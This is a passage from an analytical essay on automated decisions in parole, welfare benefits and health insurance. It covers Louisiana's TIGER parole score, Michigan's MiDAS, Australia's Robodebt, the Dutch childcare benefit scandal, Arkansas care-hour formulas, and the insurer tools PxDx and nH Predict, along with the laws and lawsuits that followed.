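The real case of Calvin Alexander closely resembles that of Leon, the invented prisoner whom software kept in prison. Alexander, who was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences in Louisiana when he got a parole hearing for September 2024. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to him to cancel it because a computerised score had put him at moderate risk of reoffending, according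 to an investigation by ProPublica and the local newsroom Verite News.

The score is called TIGER, for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The sociologist Ed Shihadeh and the lawyer Keith Nordyke, both at Louisiana State University, developed it with a federal grant. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) reports that the tool is based on what happened to more than 100,000 people over 15 years after they left the state's prisons, and that it is at least 80% accurate, compared with 62% for the 13-question form it replaced. As in the benefits example, overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the people TIGER rates as risky would have stayed out of trouble.

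TIGER draws mostly on facts from before the sentence, such as the crime, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole violations. It doesn't count anything a prisoner has done to reform. That made some sense when it was used to decide who most needed counselling, drug treatment or job training, because people with bad histories got more help. The new law uses the same history to rule out parole.

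Louisiana's earlier statute, in Justia's *2020 Louisiana Laws* (2020), normally required a unanimous vote for parole but let a majority of the panel release a prisoner who met a list of conditions. The marked-up text of McMath, Fontenot and Johnson's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) shows that a low-risk score was already one of those conditions. The panel could still release a prisoner without one by a unanimous vote. The new version, in the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, requires both a unanimous vote and a low-risk score for any ordinary grant of parole. The change to the text is small and the prediction is the same, but a prisoner without a low-risk score can no longer get ordinary parole, even if the whole panel favors release.

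The statute lets the head of the corrections department choose a "validated risk assessment instrument", and it doesn't name TIGER or define "low-risk". Lawmakers therefore voted for the bar without voting on the threshold, which weakens the defence that an elected legislature made the hard choice in advance.

When ProPublica asked, about 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, had moderate or high scores, though some would have been ineligible for parole regardless of score. The parole board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of scores between August and mid-December 2024. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses scores to exclude large groups of prisoners automatically. Nearly two thirds of Louisiana's prisoners are Black, and critics expect the rule to harm them most because the scores count drug convictions and past unemployment, which partly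 reflect where police patrol and where jobs are available.

Patrick McMath, the senator who wrote the bill, argued that hopeless applications were delaying the prisoners who most deserved release. But the number of cases before the board had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. Efficiency also can't explain why a high score leads to automatic refusal while a low one only earns a hearing before a panel, where any one member can block release. Under the argument from mercy, people would decide the refusals that Louisiana has automated.

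Alonzo Allen's case gives some idea of what a hearing could do. When he went before the board in 2021, he had the same TIGER score as Alexander and a similar record. His warden praised his work on his addiction, a board member asked whether the score might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was sober and driving a truck, and he had not broken the terms of his parole. One success doesn't show that boards generally spot the right exceptions, and the bail judges' record on overrides is a reason for doubt, but under the 2024 law nobody would have asked whether Allen's score might be wrong.

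Parole has since become rare. ProPublica found that the board freed 185 people in 2024 and 2025, down from 858 in the two years before. The score is only one cause. The same law also raised the required period without a serious disciplinary offence from one year to three, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024). Governor Jeff Landry, who pushed for the changes, had appointed five of the board's seven members. The board also says that violent offenders now make up a larger share of the prison population. Even among prisoners who got a hearing in 2025, it released only 114 of 391, according to the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

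The policy bars people from parole based on their scores, but according to that report, many of them will get out early anyway because other laws shorten sentences for good behaviour. The board has begun to review their files to set suitable conditions of supervision. The report also says that about 23% of people the board paroled returned to custody within five years, compared with nearly twice that share of all released prisoners. This suggests that the board was not releasing people recklessly under the old system, when it could parole someone despite a moderate score. It doesn't prove that parole prevents crime, since boards try to pick safer people.

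In June 2025 the legislature made an exception by creating a special panel to parole prisoners for deportation, which can ignore the score. ProPublica reported that the panel released all nine men at its first hearings in August, after a few minutes on each. One had served less than two years of a 13-year sentence for negligent homicide and obstruction of justice. The state evidently regards the score as a rule it can waive when it has other priorities.

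The score rule mainly affects people already in prison, because a companion law abolished parole for most offences committed from August 2024 (Louisiana Legislature, *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)*, 2024). *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) cites a forecast that the rollback of parole will double the prison population by 2034. Parole Project, a group that helps released prisoners, lists a few modest reforms but no repeal of the score rule in *Advancing Reentry* (2026), its review of the 2026 legislative session.

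The most promising legal challenge relies on the Constitution's ban on ex post facto laws, which increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Alexander's judge sentenced him when parole was still possible, but a score he can't change has since ruled it out. A change to parole rules violates the ban if applying it to past crimes creates a "sufficient risk" of more punishment, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana in *Jackson v. Roche* (2019). Clarke reports in *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation* that the federal appeals court for Texas and Louisiana once held that merely requiring more votes for parole might violate the ban.

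Louisiana could argue that parole was never guaranteed, and that prisoners can still ask the governor to shorten their sentences. A reduction requires four votes from the pardon board and then the governor's signature. No court appears to have decided whether the score rule is constitutional.

### The objection to prediction itself

Restoring the board's power to overrule TIGER would end the full delegation, but Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that the deeper mistake is basing such decisions on machine predictions about individuals at all. They examined eight real systems and found the same seven flaws recurring. Adding a person to the process or improving the accuracy wouldn't fix most of these flaws. The paper concludes that organisations should have to justify such systems before using them.

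An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. Dean's score indicates that he might miss court, but not why. If he forgets dates, a text reminder would help more than jail. In *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court*, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found that text reminders in New York cut missed court dates for low-level offences by 21%. An algorithm that only chooses between jail and release cannot recommend a reminder, however well it ranks people.

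The system may also predict something easier to measure than what the court cares about, such as arrests instead of crimes. Social outcomes are hard to predict too, which fits with COMPAS doing no better than a prediction based on two facts. And a system's decisions can hide its mistakes. While Louisiana paroled people like Allen, it could check whether moderate scores overstated the risk. Now it will see only what those prisoners do when they are released later, usually older and under different conditions.

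One reply is that judges also predict. A judge who jails Dean because he might run has made a forecast, probably with less data and certainly without a published error rate. Without the score, the judge still has to predict, and the prediction is harder to check. This reply is strong wherever the law makes the decision depend on risk, as New York's bail law did. The study there suggests that defendants would spend more time in jail if judges decided without scores.

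It is weaker against the claim that risk should matter less. Prediction is hardest to justify at bail, because the court has not convicted the defendant of anything and would jail him for something he may never do. At sentencing, a judge can look back at what the offender did, as Virginia's judges did with young offenders. A prisoner seeking parole, like Alexander, is already serving a sentence that a court thought he deserved. Refusing him early release because of risk withholds a benefit but does not lengthen his sentence, at least if the rules did not change while he was serving it.

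A state could also decide without forecasting, for example by releasing everyone charged with certain minor offences and holding hearings for the rest. Louisiana's parole statute offers another model in its remaining conditions, which require a clean disciplinary record, a completed class or job course, and drug treatment where needed. Software could check these conditions as mechanically as it applies the score, but a prisoner could find out what they were, dispute a wrong entry, and work to meet them. Alexander told ProPublica that he could do nothing to change his risk score once he had it.

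## Welfare benefits: whether mistakes can be undone

A government can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, although it cannot give a prisoner back a year. Full delegation therefore seems safer in welfare, and in *Mathews* the U.S. Supreme Court gave the prospect of back pay as one reason for allowing cuts before a hearing. Michigan, Australia, the Netherlands and Arkansas have all run large systems that tested this idea. The Dutch system learned from data, while the other three mainly applied fixed rules.

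### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. It compared what people reported in their unemployment claims with the wages their employers reported. People claim week by week, but employers reported wages by the quarter, so the software often spread the wages evenly across the quarter. Someone who earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other seven weeks would then appear to have earned $600 in every week of the claim and hidden it.

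MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. People had ten days to answer. If they didn't, the software could find that they had committed fraud, and the agency demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. It could collect by taking tax refunds and wages. FOX 17 (2016) reported that the state had fined innocent people tens of thousands of dollars, and that the state's auditor wanted the agency to explain its accusations better.

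The system flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, and in many of them no employee looked at the file before the finding took effect. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that when the state reviewed some of the automatic findings, 93% were wrong, a higher share than for the invented detector in the first benefits example.

A second review covered about 28,000 cases in which staff had generally been involved. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) had re-examined 14,454 of them and reversed 47.5%. The findings were therefore more reliable where people took part, though the cases may have differed in other ways. Almost half of these accusations were still wrong. Averaging quarterly wages caused 72% of the reversals, and an employee who saw only the averaged figure would have had little reason to doubt it.

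The agency ended automatic findings in August 2015, and since then only trained staff have made them. Grant Bauserman and two other claimants sued on behalf of everyone in their position. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state settled for $20 million that autumn. According to Bridge Michigan, the system had flagged 40,000 people with valid claims.

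### The averaging error in Robodebt

Australia made nearly the same mistake with about ten times as many people. Its welfare department compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the yearly income in their tax records. If the two didn't match, the department asked the person to explain the difference. If the person didn't reply, or couldn't find the payslips, the department divided the yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

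Suppose Mia works from July to December and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job, and for the rest of the tax year she earns nothing and claims a benefit of A$560 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight.

| Mia's fortnights on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
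|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$450 |
| Correct benefit | A$560 | A$110 |
| Benefit paid | A$560 | A$560 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Mia reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the calculation gives her a debt of A$5,850. Such debts often carried a 10% recovery fee. Averaging gives the same result for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and concealed it. It is accurate for people with steady earnings but not for people who find or lose a job during the year, which is when many people need benefits. The Royal Commission's expert on the subject, writing for Austaxpolicy, called the practice completely flawed and said it suited students particularly badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

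Officials had used averaging before, but they had usually asked employers for the payslips first. Robodebt saved that work by making Mia prove that she owed nothing, sometimes with payslips several years old. This let the department go from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In the first year, staff still did much of the averaging by hand, which produced the same false debts.

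Many people could have stopped Robodebt. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. A tribunal then repeatedly rejected averaged debts, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department accepted these rulings without appealing but kept using averaging for everyone else, so each ruling helped only the person who had won it. One challenge can fix many cases, as Citron hopes, only if the agency applies the result to the other cases.

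The scheme ended in November 2019, when the government conceded in a test case that such a debt had no legal basis. Mortgage Business reports that by then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how the government designed the scheme and why it continued, and made 57 recommendations. It found that the scheme gave inaccurate results and didn't comply with the Social Security Act, according to an overview of its report from APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's conclusion that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

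### The Dutch model and the Dutch law

The Dutch childcare benefit scandal involved a model that learned from data. The tax authority used it to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, and one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen (DutchNews.nl, 2021). An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official got no information about why a score was high.

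So the model picked families for an investigation, and a person conducted it. The law, as officials and courts then interpreted it, determined the size of the bills. Childcare benefit covers only part of the cost of childcare, and the tax authority held that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share had no right to any benefit for that year. The highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

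Suppose a family's childcare costs €14,000, the benefit covers €12,000 of it, and the parents can document payments of only €13,600. A proportionate rule would reclaim about €340. The Dutch rule reclaimed the whole €12,000, and several such years could ruin a family. Chermaine Leysner, a student with three children under six, got a bill for more than €100,000, according to *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe*, an article reposted by Against Child Trafficking. Officials also labelled many parents' mistakes deliberate or grossly negligent, which shut those parents out of ordinary payment plans.

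Many families came under suspicion without the model flagging them. Fraud teams investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to parents who used them, assuming that most were cheating. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) overstates the algorithm's role by attributing the false accusations against tens of thousands of parents to its design. Whether or not the model had flagged it, a family could lose €12,000 over a missing €400. Under a proportionate rule, the family would have owed €340.

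The model still added to the harm. Selecting people for a check does little harm if the check is fair, but this one wasn't, and using citizenship as an input made foreign parents more likely to face it. A reviewer who had no explanation for the score could hardly notice that citizenship had contributed to it.

### Care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled people on Medicaid dress, bathe and eat at home. The programme served about 8,800 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). Until 2016 a nurse used professional judgment to decide how many hours of care each person needed. The state then replaced that judgment with an algorithm, which used the nurse's answers to a long questionnaire to sort people into groups, each with a set number of hours.

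The people who sued said their hours of help had fallen by 43% on average, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The older programmes had allowed up to 48 or 56 hours a week, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports. For someone on 56 hours, a 43% cut would reduce help from eight hours a day to about four and a half. The software had also miscalculated the hours of people with cerebral palsy, an error that came to light during the litigation.

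The claimants won because the state hadn't given people the proper notice of its new formula that they had a right to, so it could use the same formula again once it did. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour, and in May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it had properly adopted it as a rule. The Arkansas Department of Human Services explains that its public notice hadn't mentioned the nature and significance of the formula. The department then passed an emergency rule and kept using the formula. Griffen held it in contempt, but the Supreme Court overturned that decision by five votes to two because he had only required the department to adopt a rule, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

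Stopping the algorithm had also caused a backlog. The department said it had no other way to enrol people or carry out regular assessments, and within weeks it had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 people due for their annual assessment. An agency that gives up its old method may not be able to return to it easily, even under a court order.

The state brought in a different system in 2019. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the claimants' side, reports that the system found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, and that many of them lost their care before they could appeal. Its writers say they had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal.

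### Australia's assessors can't overrule the software

Three years after the Royal Commission reported, Australia has an arrangement much like the one in Arkansas. An assessor interviews an older person who needs help at home and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels. The health department insists that the process is rule-based and not AI (HelloCare, 2025), and the Australian National Audit Office also describes the algorithm as rules-based.

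In May 2025 official guidance still let assessors adjust the result. They lost that power on 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act took effect. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the government had decided on this change before its 2024–25 budget. An official still makes the formal decision but, according to internal emails released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), must follow the method set out in the rules, and so has no authority to reach a different result.

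Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that requests for review have risen nearly sixfold since then. In mid-2026 the department began letting assessors reopen and amend assessments. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* distinguishes this from overruling the outcome. An assessor can now fix a wrong answer, but if all the answers are right and the funding level is still too low, the only way to raise it is to record something untrue.

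The Senate also passed an opposition bill for human oversight, which only the governing Labor party opposed. The minister, Sam Rae, offered a narrower option that would let officials refer cases to the head of the department, according to The Weekly SOURCE (2026). In October the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and that the law gave assessors no power to replace the system's decisions. The department had also not complied with two of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automated decisions, as EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports. The Ombudsman didn't test how often the tool gets a case wrong, so there is still no error rate to compare with Michigan's.

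In November a parliamentary committee recommended that clinicians again be able to override the algorithm (Cedar News, *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed*, 2026), but they still cannot. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithm is due in the first half of that year. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) points out that an override wouldn't repair the scoring. It would help people whose assessor notices a problem, but everyone else would still depend on the formula.

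Delay makes these errors harder to undo, because a successful review doesn't restore someone's ability to live at home if they lost it during the review. According to the audit office, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days. The Inspector-General of Aged Care (2026) lists flaws in the tool and long waits among the things that often speed up older people's decline.

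Disability support may come under similar rules. According to an internal briefing reported by Guardian Australia, a computer program would generate people's support plans for the National Disability Insurance Scheme from mid-2026. Staff could not amend the plans, and the appeals tribunal could no longer change a plan or restore funding. This would go further than the aged-care rules because it would limit the tribunal's powers as well as staff discretion. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney urged Parliament to learn from Robodebt and the aged-care tool before expanding automated decisions in the scheme. By mid-August a bill to reform the scheme was close to passing with opposition support, according to SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026). It isn't clear whether the agency has begun to issue computer-generated plans, or whether the final rules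 let staff change them.

A programmed rule can also become unlawful when the law changes. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the TCF* examined a system that kept cancelling jobseekers' income support, possibly unlawfully, because the government had changed the law without updating the software.

### New York's human-review rule

New York has tried to prevent such arrangements with the LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government), which became law on 21 December 2024, according to BillTrack50. The text published by the New York State Senate bars state agencies from using automated decision-making to deliver public benefits unless the system is subject to "continued and operational meaningful human review". The same condition applies to systems that materially affect someone's rights, safety or welfare.

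The act also defines that review, which many such laws don't. As first enacted, *N.Y. State Tech. Law § 401* requires reviewers to understand the system's risks and limitations, have training in its use, and have authority to approve, deny or modify its decisions. The Dutch officials wouldn't have qualified, because nobody told them what a score was based on. Australia's aged-care assessors wouldn't either, because they can't modify the outcome. But even a reviewer who met every condition would have had to apply the Dutch rule that took back a whole year's benefit.

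New York amended the act in February 2025, before the review rule was due to take effect. The teachers' union NYSUT (2025) describes the amended law as requiring human review of automated systems "that use AI". A duty limited in that way would miss some of the worst systems described here. Dividing a year's income by 26 isn't AI under any usual definition, and the Australian department already defends its aged-care tool by distinguishing AI from other automation. Another 2025 bill, also published by the New York State Senate, would apply the original review rule to "government agencies" instead of only state agencies.

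### What the money restored

Michigan finished its reviews in August 2017 and began refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The $20 million settlement came five years later. The Dutch state has promised recognised victims at least €30,000 each. That is generous compared with the other schemes, but less than a third of Leysner's bill.

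Robodebt's victims have been repaid in several rounds. In 2020 the government reduced all averaged debts to zero, and it repaid what it had collected, with interest under the first class action settlement. That settlement also paid out about A$112 million in 2022. According to SBS News, the claimants appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered facts that had not been considered in the settlement. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, an average of A$3,800 for each of about 125,000 registered claimants. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the A$1.73 billion in debts it raised.

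The money was refunded, but someone who received a false debt in 2016 waited about four years for the refund and ten for the latest compensation. Meanwhile, some people had gone without food, and the Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. During her nine-year ordeal, Leysner went through depression and burnout and separated from her children's father. The payments can compensate for some of this, but they can't reverse it. In Arkansas, a refund would make little sense even in principle, because people had lost help getting out of bed on a particular morning.

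Compensation also didn't reach everyone. In 2020 the government cancelled the averaged debts of all those affected, whether or not they had complained. But people had to register by 6 March 2026 to get a share of the new A$475 million settlement (Federal Court of Australia, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2025). Many of the false debts had arisen because people didn't answer a government letter, and anyone who didn't answer the settlement notice by registering got none of the new money.

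## Health care: refusing to pay for treatment and deciding who is treated first

A refund for a wrongly refused treatment comes too late for a patient who went without it. American health insurers refuse millions of requests a year, and several states now forbid them to leave those refusals to software. But in emergency departments and transplant services, a patient can get worse or die while waiting for a person to decide.

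### How insurers refuse to pay

An American insurer can review a treatment before or after the patient receives it. Under prior authorisation, the doctor has to ask for approval before treating the patient. The doctor's office sends codes for the diagnosis and the proposed treatment, often with clinical notes. The insurer's staff or software compare these with its criteria for medical necessity, meaning whether the treatment suits the patient's condition. The insurer approves requests that clearly meet the criteria and usually sends the rest to a nurse and then to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer. A mistake at this stage may leave the patient untreated. In claims review, the insurer decides whether to pay for treatment the patient has already had, so a mistake may leave the patient in debt.

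Some of the best figures cover Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the rates below, and the last two counts are calculated from them.

| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
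| Requests for prior authorisation | | 52.8 million |
| Refused in whole or part | 7.7% of requests | 4.1 million |
| Appealed to the insurer | 11.5% of refusals | about 470,000 |
| Reversed in whole or part | 80.7% of appeals | about 380,000 |

In a partial refusal, an insurer might approve ten of 14 therapy sessions. KFF notes that a reversal can mean the first request lacked a document, so it doesn't prove that the insurer misjudged the case. The reversals also don't show that 80% of the unappealed refusals were wrong. But there were about 3.6 million unappealed refusals, and if only one in ten was wrong, there would be almost as many mistakes among them as there were refusals reversed on appeal.

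Refusal rates are also a poor way to compare insurers. UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%. However, Elevance received three times as many requests per member, so both refused about 13 requests per 100 members.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, to review claims after treatment. It checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was on a list of acceptable reasons for the procedure. If it was, Cigna paid automatically, as the reporter Maya Miller explained to PBS. Cigna sent the other claims to its doctors in batches. According to company documents obtained by ProPublica, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

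That comes to 100 hours of medical review for all 300,000. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports the claim that one medical director rejected 60,000 in a month, which would take 20 hours at the same speed. Marek, the invented bank employee with two buttons, spends 75 times as long on each case. If these accounts are right, Cigna involved a doctor in every refusal but had in effect fully delegated the refusals to a fixed list that involved no AI.

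A list like this is more useful for approving claims than for refusing them. A match is some evidence that the test was appropriate, but a missing match may only mean that the patient had an unusual reason for the test, which a doctor could find in the notes.

Cigna defended PxDx as a standard review like those of other insurers, according to Healthcare Dive. It also said that a refusal shouldn't cost patients extra if they use in-network doctors. Patients sued in California in 2023, and one question in the case is whether an algorithm can provide the individual review that state law requires. Cigna was still fighting a lawsuit over PxDx in September 2026 (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

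### What the UnitedHealth case has and hasn't established

UnitedHealth, the country's largest Medicare Advantage insurer, faces a lawsuit over stopping payment for care that patients were still receiving. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

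The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar past patients. The patients allege that UnitedHealth used it in place of doctors to decide when to stop paying, and that staff had to follow it or risk losing their jobs. They also allege that the company knew the refusals were unreliable, because patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time.

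Many people have since repeated that figure as a 90% error rate. Potter traces it to the complaint, which also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and we would not know how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegation and suggests that part of it relies on data from the whole Medicare Advantage market.

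UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a different process. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator can't tell whether the care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who decide without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the tool to plan for a patient's discharge and to help set the date of the next review.

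Even on this account, the tool could affect who loses coverage, because it influences when a coordinator next has to approve the stay or send it to someone who can end it. Potter also cites internal documents showing that naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's predictions, or about five hours for a 20-day stay. Even if the target applied only to averages, coordinators would have had good reason to question a stay once it passed the predicted length.

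No court has decided whether nH Predict denied anyone coverage. In February 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed most of the claims because the Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them. It let the contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions. At that stage the court had to assume that the patients' allegations were true.

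In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce records on how the tool worked, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and what incentives staff had to use it. The court didn't require the company to hand over the source code. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This finding doesn't show that the tool caused the refusals or that they were wrong.

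A judge gave UnitedHealth until 29 April to produce the documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. Under Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than four years after Lokken's death. A win for the patients would mainly show that UnitedHealth broke a promise in its own documents, so it wouldn't establish a general right to have a doctor decide.

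### Rules that let software approve but not refuse

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an insurer's software must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and can't rely solely on group data. Only a licensed doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, not the software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. This rule applies even if the insurer approves ten sessions out of 14, or keeps postponing a decision without refusing care.

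Other states have passed similar laws. Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse determination, even in part, while Nebraska only forbids insurers from using AI as the sole basis for one. Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal personally and use independent medical judgment.

The federal rules for Medicare Advantage have nearly the same effect. A doctor or another suitable health professional must review a refusal based on medical necessity. Since 2024, insurers also may not apply stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare does. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees the program, told insurers that they can't end someone's care solely because of a predicted length of stay. If UnitedHealth did what the patients allege, it would break this rule today.

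All these rules let software approve requests by itself, for good reasons. A doctor has already judged that the treatment is needed, usually after examining the patient. Approving the request follows that judgment, while refusing it overrules the only clinician who has seen the patient. The insurer also has more reason to look for wrong approvals, which cost it money, than for wrong refusals, which save it money.

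The rules are also practical. If a doctor spent ten minutes on each of the 4.1 million refusals in Medicare Advantage, the work would keep about 400 doctors busy for a year. Reviewing all 52.8 million requests at the same pace would take more than 5,000 doctors.

Approving treatment can also do harm, since some patients get operations or injections that don't help them. A more serious weakness is that a doctor's signature is enough to comply with most of these laws, and none of them sets a minimum review time. The doctor also sees only the cases that the software declined to approve, which makes automation bias more likely. A state would need logs like Cigna's to find out whether its law had changed anything.

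### Why state law misses many workers

Many employees don't have these protections because the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), a federal law on workplace benefits, overrides state laws relating to employers' benefit plans. States may still regulate insurance, so SB 1120 covers Californians whose employers buy policies from an insurer. But most large employers pay for their workers' care themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. State insurance law doesn't apply to these self-insured plans, which cover roughly two thirds of Americans with health coverage through work. An insurer could use the same software to refuse claims under both kinds of plan, but SB 1120 might protect only the patients whose employers bought a policy.

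ERISA also limits what a patient can win. Juan Davila's insurer wouldn't pay for the painkiller his doctor prescribed until he had tried cheaper ones. He took one and said it gave him bleeding ulcers that put him in hospital. In 2004 the U.S. Supreme Court held that ERISA barred his claim for damages under Texas law. ERISA itself generally lets a patient recover the refused benefit, but not compensation for the harm the refusal caused. So even when a patient successfully challenges a wrongful refusal, the insurer often pays little more than the treatment would have cost.

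*An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) explains law professor Jennifer Oliva's proposal to regulate the software instead of the health plan. Companies would have to prove that a coverage algorithm works before selling it, much as makers of high-risk medical devices do, and state offices would monitor it afterwards. States already regulate products that benefit plans buy, so courts might accept this where they would reject a rule about the plans themselves. Oliva concedes that they might not, but argues that even then the law would cover everyone except members of self-insured plans.

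### Medicare pays companies to find savings

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, has rarely required prior authorisation. On 1 January 2026, CMS began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Doctors there need approval for selected procedures that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine and nerve stimulators. Private technology companies handle the requests with the help of AI. A human clinician must review every refusal, Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, but the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim.

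A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, but this may not deter it much from refusing treatment. In 2022, people appealed 6.4% of the refusals in traditional Medicare's older prior authorisation programmes, and 28.7% of those appeals succeeded. If WISeR followed the same pattern, the companies would lose their payment on fewer than 2% of refusals. However, CMS also reduces the pay of companies that score poorly on quality.

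The launch went badly. In February CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. The Arizona contractor had sent no letters at all. Hospitals in Washington state said approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) found doctors and patients who called the trial "horrendous". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the programme's records, which include reports of harm to patients, according to Cohen (2026) in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. Hanson notes that CMS's letters to the contractors don't establish whether anyone lost care they needed. The companies mostly blamed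 a rushed start.

The first results appeared in October, in a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA*. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the changes in how often doctors performed these procedures:

| Services | Six WISeR states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections in the spine | −7% | +14% |
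| Other services in WISeR | −22% | −4% |
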